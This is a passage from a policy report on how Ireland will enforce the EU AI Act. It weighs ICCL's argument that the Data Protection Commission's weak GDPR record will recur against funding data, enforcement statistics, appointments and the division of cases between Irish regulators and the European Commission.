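ICCL also wanted separate staff for sandboxes, so that regulators would not take investigators off enforcement to run them. The Irish structure partly avoids this problem because the AI Office, which does not investigate companies, runs the sandbox. But market surveillance authorities must decide whether companies may test high-risk systems in real-world conditions, and can suspend or change those tests. In a small regulator, the same few specialists might have to oversee these tests and investigate complaints.

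### Requests for money since the survey

Before the government listed it, IHREC stressed in its *Submission to the Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules* that it would need adequate money, technical means and staff to do the work. In October 2025 it asked the Oireachtas AI committee for ring-fenced funding over several years, the Law Society Gazette reported. A body that knows its income for only one year will find it hard to offer a data scientist a permanent job.

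The Ombudsman for Children's Office was more specific in April 2026. It said that it would need:

- lawyers who can draft requests that fit its existing statutory powers;
- staff with enough technical training to follow a test and question the results;
- people to deal regularly with market surveillance authorities in every sector where AI affects children;
- procedures for deciding when documents are inadequate and a test is justified.

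The Office noted that the General Scheme provided no additional resources for this. It asked for an explicit funding provision, access to the AI Office's technical experts and a place in the forum where the regulators meet. The law that the Oireachtas passed includes none of these. Section 9 offers expert help only to competent authorities, and the forum is also for them. The DPC and Coimisiún na Meán qualify because they are also market surveillance authorities, but the other seven rights authorities do not.

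The Ombudsman for Children's Office got a clearer requirement that market surveillance authorities notify rights authorities of serious incidents, but the government did not accept its request for compulsory testing guidelines. The minister can still decide whether to set out a procedure.

The government can increase the rights authorities' budgets without changing the Act, so the lack of a funding section for them does not prove that they will get no money. The AI Office has its own funding section, but the Oireachtas memorandum gives no figure for it.

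Market surveillance authorities cannot expect to fund their work from fines, because all fines go to the Exchequer, the state's central fund. Each side in an adjudication also pays its own costs, so a regulator could win a case against a large company and still have to cover its legal bill from its ordinary budget.

The AI Act requires Ireland to report to the Commission every two years on the money and staff of its competent authorities, and to assess whether these are adequate. The requirement does not cover the seven bodies that are only fundamental-rights authorities. Shrishak reminded Burke that the first report was due by 2 August 2025. The next is due by 2 August 2027, four months before the Annex III duties begin.

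## Will Ireland repeat its record on data protection?

Besides money and staff, ICCL worries that Ireland will repeat its poor record on data protection. Its July 2024 submission told the government that Ireland was losing credibility as the EU's main technology regulator because of its "lethargic enforcement of the GDPR", and that the AI Act was an opportunity for a "new chapter of robust enforcement". A year later, days before the deadline for naming regulators, ICCL was less hopeful. It still saw the Act as a chance for a fresh start after a decade of scandals over tax, technology and data, but it expected the poor record to continue unless the state acted at once.

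Together, ICCL's statements make the following argument:

1. Ireland enforced the GDPR weakly against large technology companies.
2. The causes were a soft regulatory culture, a lack of resources and closeness to the industry.
3. The same causes affect Ireland's enforcement of the AI Act.
4. Ireland will therefore probably enforce the AI Act weakly too.

The argument also depends on Ireland having as much control over AI Act cases as over GDPR cases, which is no longer true for the largest companies.

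### How the GDPR put Ireland in charge

Under Article 56 of the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cases about the company's cross-border use of personal data. In *5 years*, a report on the GDPR's first five years, ICCL senior fellow Johnny Ryan (2023) noted that the DPC is that regulator for Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft.

Suppose a woman in Madrid complains about Instagram. The Spanish regulator passes her complaint to Dublin, where the DPC investigates and writes a draft decision. The other regulators concerned then have four weeks to object. If the DPC does not accept an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, settles the dispute by majority vote. The DPC must follow the result in its final decision.

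The other regulators can therefore correct a weak draft, but they can do little until the DPC writes one. Article 66 allows a regulator to take urgent measures in its own country for up to three months, so Ryan's statement that the others could not intervene at all before there is a draft is slightly too strong. A slow lead regulator can still hold up a final decision for the whole EU.

### ICCL's figures for 2018 to 2022

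Ryan took the final cross-border decisions dated May 2018 to November 2022 from the EDPB's public register and added three Irish decisions from January 2023 that were not yet listed. He left out "amicable resolutions", in which the DPC closes a complaint because the company and the complainant have settled it. The EDPB had overruled the DPC in six of the remaining eight Irish decisions, or 75 per cent.

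Newspapers widely reported the figure of three quarters, but ICCL soon corrected it. The EDPB had reclassified one decision in its register, and the updated web page for ICCL's *5 years* (2023) gives 67 per cent, which fits six decisions out of nine. ICCL also said at first that the share would have been 88 per cent without the three January decisions. This can't be right, because only five decisions would have remained, and no whole number out of five is 88 per cent.

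Only one other country had been overruled, in a single case, although Germany had completed 60 such decisions and France 54. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ireland. The DPC's cases concerned platforms with users in every member state, so more regulators had a reason to object. ICCL also counted a decision as overruled whenever the EDPB issued a binding decision on it, even if the Board changed only part of the draft.

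The low number of decisions supports ICCL's case better than the percentage does. The DPC completed eight or nine cross-border investigations in almost five years, while serving as lead regulator for most of the world's biggest technology companies. According to Ryan, it closed 83 per cent of cross-border complaints by amicable resolution, and 87 per cent of the complaints concerned the same eight companies. A settlement may suit someone who only wants an old account deleted, but it leaves the company's general practice unexamined. Ryan argued that EDPB guidelines rule out settlements with repeat offenders or on matters likely to affect many people.

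On television, Helen Dixon, then the Data Protection Commissioner, rejected the report. According to ICCL's *Statement on remarks by Data Protection Commissioner on RTE Six One News* (2023), she did not accept the word "overruled" and said of the 75 per cent figure, "I'm not sure it is even a statistic". "Overruled" is a reasonable word, since the EDPB's decision overrides the DPC's draft, and ICCL said the Board had demanded tougher measures every time.

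Dixon had made a stronger defence two months earlier. The DPC had concluded 17 large inquiries in 2022 and imposed more than €1 billion in fines, two thirds of the total across Europe, as RTÉ's *EU failing to police how big tech uses data* (2023) reported. But the DPC did not always want the fines it imposed. In the week of Dixon's television interview, it announced a record €1.2 billion fine against Meta. It had originally proposed no fine, and the EDPB found that the original proposal did not comply with the GDPR.

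Like ICCL, the Oireachtas justice committee has criticised the DPC. In 2021 it expressed "serious concern" about reports of slow progress in some DPC cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data protection watchdog in dispute with Dáil committee over 'inaccurate data'*. Almost 18 months later the DPC wrote to the committee to complain of inaccuracies in its report, but the committee said it was satisfied with how it had produced the report.

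Ryan is also in a legal dispute with the regulator he assesses. In 2018 he complained to the DPC about Google's system for auctioning online advertisements, and later went to court over how the regulator handled his complaint. Echo Live's *Court dismisses academic's challenge against DPC over investigation into Google complaint* reported that the Court of Appeal dismissed his claim that the DPC had failed to investigate fully. The High Court had already held that the DPC could complete its own inquiry before returning to his complaint, so a case can take many years without the DPC breaking the law.

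### What the DPC has done since

The DPC's fines now look more impressive. It imposed €652 million in 2024, according to the GRC Report's *Irish DPC Report Shows Continued AI Scrutiny, Record Fines, & Public Concern*, and €531 million in 2025. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the total since May 2018 at €4.04 billion. Almost 30 per cent of that is the Meta fine, which the DPC did not originally propose. ICCL's figures do not show how many other fines rose after the EDPB intervened, because a "tougher measure" can also be an order or an additional finding.

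In its largest recent case, the DPC fined TikTok €530 million in April 2025 over transfers of European users' data to China, and the other regulators agreed with the decision. Their agreement is better evidence of change than the size of the fine, because in several earlier cases the EDPB had to make the DPC act more firmly.

However, large investigations of technology companies are still rare. The DPC issued only four final decisions in large inquiries in 2025, and the other three concerned the Department of Social Protection, the City of Dublin Education and Training Board, and the University of Limerick. Settlements are still common. The DPC notified other European regulators of 163 amicable resolutions in 2025, 41 per cent more than in 2024.

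Much of the €4.04 billion may not reach the state for years, if at all. The DPC's fines go to the Exchequer only after a court confirms them. Des Hogan, the DPC's chairperson, said companies were appealing in all but two of the cases involving large platforms, according to the Irish Examiner's *Commission facing Big Tech's 'very well-resourced legal teams' in data protection cases*. Hogan expected the courts to overturn some decisions but thought most were defensible. AI Act fines could take just as long, because most also need High Court confirmation and large companies have good reason to contest them.

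### Money, culture and closeness to industry

ICCL's own research undermines part of its explanation. Ryan's report found that a lack of funding did "not appear to be the primary cause" of weak GDPR enforcement. The DPC's budget had risen from less than €5 million in 2016 to €23 million in 2022, the fifth largest among data protection authorities in the European Economic Area. It rose to €26.2 million in 2023, according to a ministerial statement to the Oireachtas (2023), and to €29.1 million in 2025. By the end of 2025 the DPC had 295 staff, up from 210 two years earlier.

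Money could matter more under the AI Act. Most of the regulators have much smaller budgets for technology cases than the DPC, and the rights bodies that answered ICCL's survey had received no extra money. Even the DPC has trouble keeping up. In 2025 it received 16,160 new cases, 45 per cent more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, while its funding grew by only about €1 million. Dale Sunderland, one of its three commissioners, said in May 2026 that the DPC needed more staff and technical expertise and that the GDPR remained its top priority, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’*.

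Culture is harder to measure. ICCL wants regulators to be "investigative and sceptical". Its best evidence that the DPC lacked this culture is that it made few decisions, reached many settlements and wrote drafts that other regulators found too lenient. ICCL also notes that the DPC sued the EDPB after the Board told it to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data further. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in January 2025. The DPC was arguing for less investigation, but the lawsuit alone is weak evidence of a soft culture, because a regulator can object to others choosing its investigations without wanting to protect the company.

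ICCL's concerns about closeness to industry have focused on appointments. Niamh Sweeney, who previously worked for Meta, became the DPC's third commissioner in October 2025. ICCL complained to the European Commission that Ireland had not ensured an independent and impartial selection process. Ryan took the matter to the Oireachtas justice committee on 24 March 2026. He said on Mastodon that he would present new information about the selection, and that the previous commissioner had just joined Meta's main law firm, which represents the company in lawsuits against the DPC (johnnyryan, 2026).

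The next day, another johnnyryan (2026) post described the documents. Ryan said the Department of Justice's criteria had favoured general management and kept any serious enforcer off the shortlist. He also said that the interviews covered expertise for only ten minutes, and that a corporate lawyer who works for large technology companies led that part.

The government and the DPC had defended the appointment when ICCL first complained or in later hearings:

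- The Department of Justice was "fully satisfied" with it, according to the Irish Examiner's *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*.
- Hogan rejected criticism of it before the Oireachtas AI committee.
- The European Commission said that it had no power to act on such appointments, RTÉ reported. Its spokesperson added that EU law requires a transparent procedure and suitably qualified candidates.

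The department's statement came months before Ryan's testimony, so it does not address his points about the criteria and interviews. The Commission's reply concerned only its own powers. If Ryan's account is right, the process gave too little weight to the skills an enforcer needs. That would not show that Sweeney favours Meta, and she is one of three commissioners.

A bigger problem for ICCL's argument is that someone appointed in October 2025 cannot have caused weak enforcement between 2018 and 2022. The appointment is a reason to worry about future cases, but ICCL would need other evidence to show that closeness to industry explains the earlier weak enforcement.

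An MEP who helped negotiate the Digital Omnibus has also raised the issue. In *Ireland's digital moment*, published in The Parliament Magazine, the MEP called Ireland's proximity to industry an asset because it gives insight into how regulation works in practice, but wrote that it also obliges Ireland to show that it serves the wider European interest.

In November 2026, music industry representatives told an Oireachtas committee that people abroad see Ireland as "light touch" on AI because it relies on technology companies, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation* (2026). James Geoghegan, a member of the Dáil for the governing party Fine Gael, called the remarks "fairly charged", and the committee decided to question the Department of Enterprise. The music industry has a financial interest in stricter rules because AI companies can train models on its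 recordings. Its representatives gave evidence about Ireland's reputation, not about any case that an Irish regulator had mishandled. The European Commission, rather than Ireland, also enforces the AI Act's copyright duties for general-purpose models.

### How the DPC has supervised AI

The DPC has regulated AI under the GDPR for years, and that work is a more direct guide to how Ireland might enforce the AI Act than the DPC's old fines. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reported in September that it had dealt with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, including large language models, facial recognition and recommender systems from companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok.

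Most of this work was voluntary. As the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) explains, a company shows the DPC a planned product, and the supervision team looks for risks before the launch, separately from any formal inquiry. Most contacts ended with recommendations, and the DPC says they brought significant improvements in transparency, the protection of children and the amount of data companies use. Sunderland said companies had mostly accepted the recommendations.

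In a recent example of this approach, several companies promised not to train their models on private messages that AI agents could read on a user's behalf, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026). The companies had planned this training, which would have exposed the messages of friends and colleagues who had never agreed to it. A formal inquiry might have reached the same result only after the training was over.

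ICCL could reasonably reply that these talks are private and that the DPC is judging its own success. The December statement does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they keep their promises. The DPC says it will take further action where necessary, and it has sometimes gone beyond talks, as in April 2025, when it opened an inquiry into X's use of European users' data to train generative AI. Its record on AI is therefore more active than "lethargic" suggests, but the DPC relies heavily on cooperation, which will help least with a company that refuses to change.

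### Who would handle an AI Act case?

The AI Act has no general equivalent of the GDPR's lead-authority rule. Each member state has its own authorities, as Matheson's *Ireland adopts distributed model for AI oversight* notes, and each authority can act on AI systems in its own market, wherever the provider is headquartered.

Under the GDPR, other regulators have to wait for a draft decision from Ireland, but under the AI Act they could act against an Irish company by themselves. If a Dublin company built hiring software on another firm's model and sold it in France, the French authority could investigate the software and order the company to correct it once the high-risk rules apply. If the company refused, France could ban the software from its market under Article 79 and notify the Commission and the other states. If nobody objected within three months, or 30 days for a prohibited practice,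 the ban would count as justified and the other states would have to take appropriate measures too. If Ireland objected, the Commission would decide whether the ban was justified.

Ireland would still have some practical influence, because the company's engineers and records would probably be in Dublin, where French inspectors cannot simply enter a building. The inspectors could ask the Irish authority for help under EU market surveillance rules, but a reluctant authority might slow them down.

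Most of the responsibility for the largest technology companies has moved to the European Commission, through its powers over general-purpose models and the Omnibus rules on very large platforms and on systems that companies build on their own models.

| Case | Data protection law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model from a company with its EU base in Dublin | DPC leads on the use of personal data | European Commission |
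| That company's own chatbot | DPC leads | Normally the European Commission |
| TikTok's recommender system | DPC leads | European Commission |
| The Dublin company's hiring software, sold in France | DPC leads on the company's own cross-border use of personal data | French or Irish authority |
| Facial recognition by the Irish police | DPC | DPC |

The TikTok complaint that Shrishak described to the minister in 2025 would therefore now be a case for the Commission's AI Office, because TikTok is a very large platform under EU law and its recommender is part of the service. A passive Irish regulator could no longer block the case, but no other country's regulator could take it if the Commission did nothing. ICCL has reason to worry about that, since Ryan's report called the Commission "acquiescent" about the Irish government's refusal to hold an independent review of the DPC. By then, according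 to ICCL's *Digital Rights* page, the Commission had agreed to check the progress of large GDPR cases regularly, after action by ICCL.

The DPC could still use the GDPR to examine how TikTok uses children's data to choose videos. Its record with large platforms therefore matters for AI, but mostly through its enforcement of data protection law.

Under the AI Act, Irish regulators will mainly deal with smaller providers, employers and other organisations that use AI, and the state. The DPC's area includes policing, migration and the courts, so its past work on public bodies is a better guide here than the cases in ICCL's 2023 figures. In 2025 the DPC completed an investigation into the Department of Social Protection's use of facial matching for the Public Services Card, an identity card for people who use public services. ICCL's website summarised the result as a finding that the database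 of millions of faces was illegal. The DPC was therefore willing to act against a government department over biometric technology, which is close to its work under the AI Act.

The Data Protection Commission does not yet have all its supervision and enforcement powers under the AI Act. Its *What is the DPC's role to regulate Artificial Intelligence?* says that "forthcoming legislation" will provide them.
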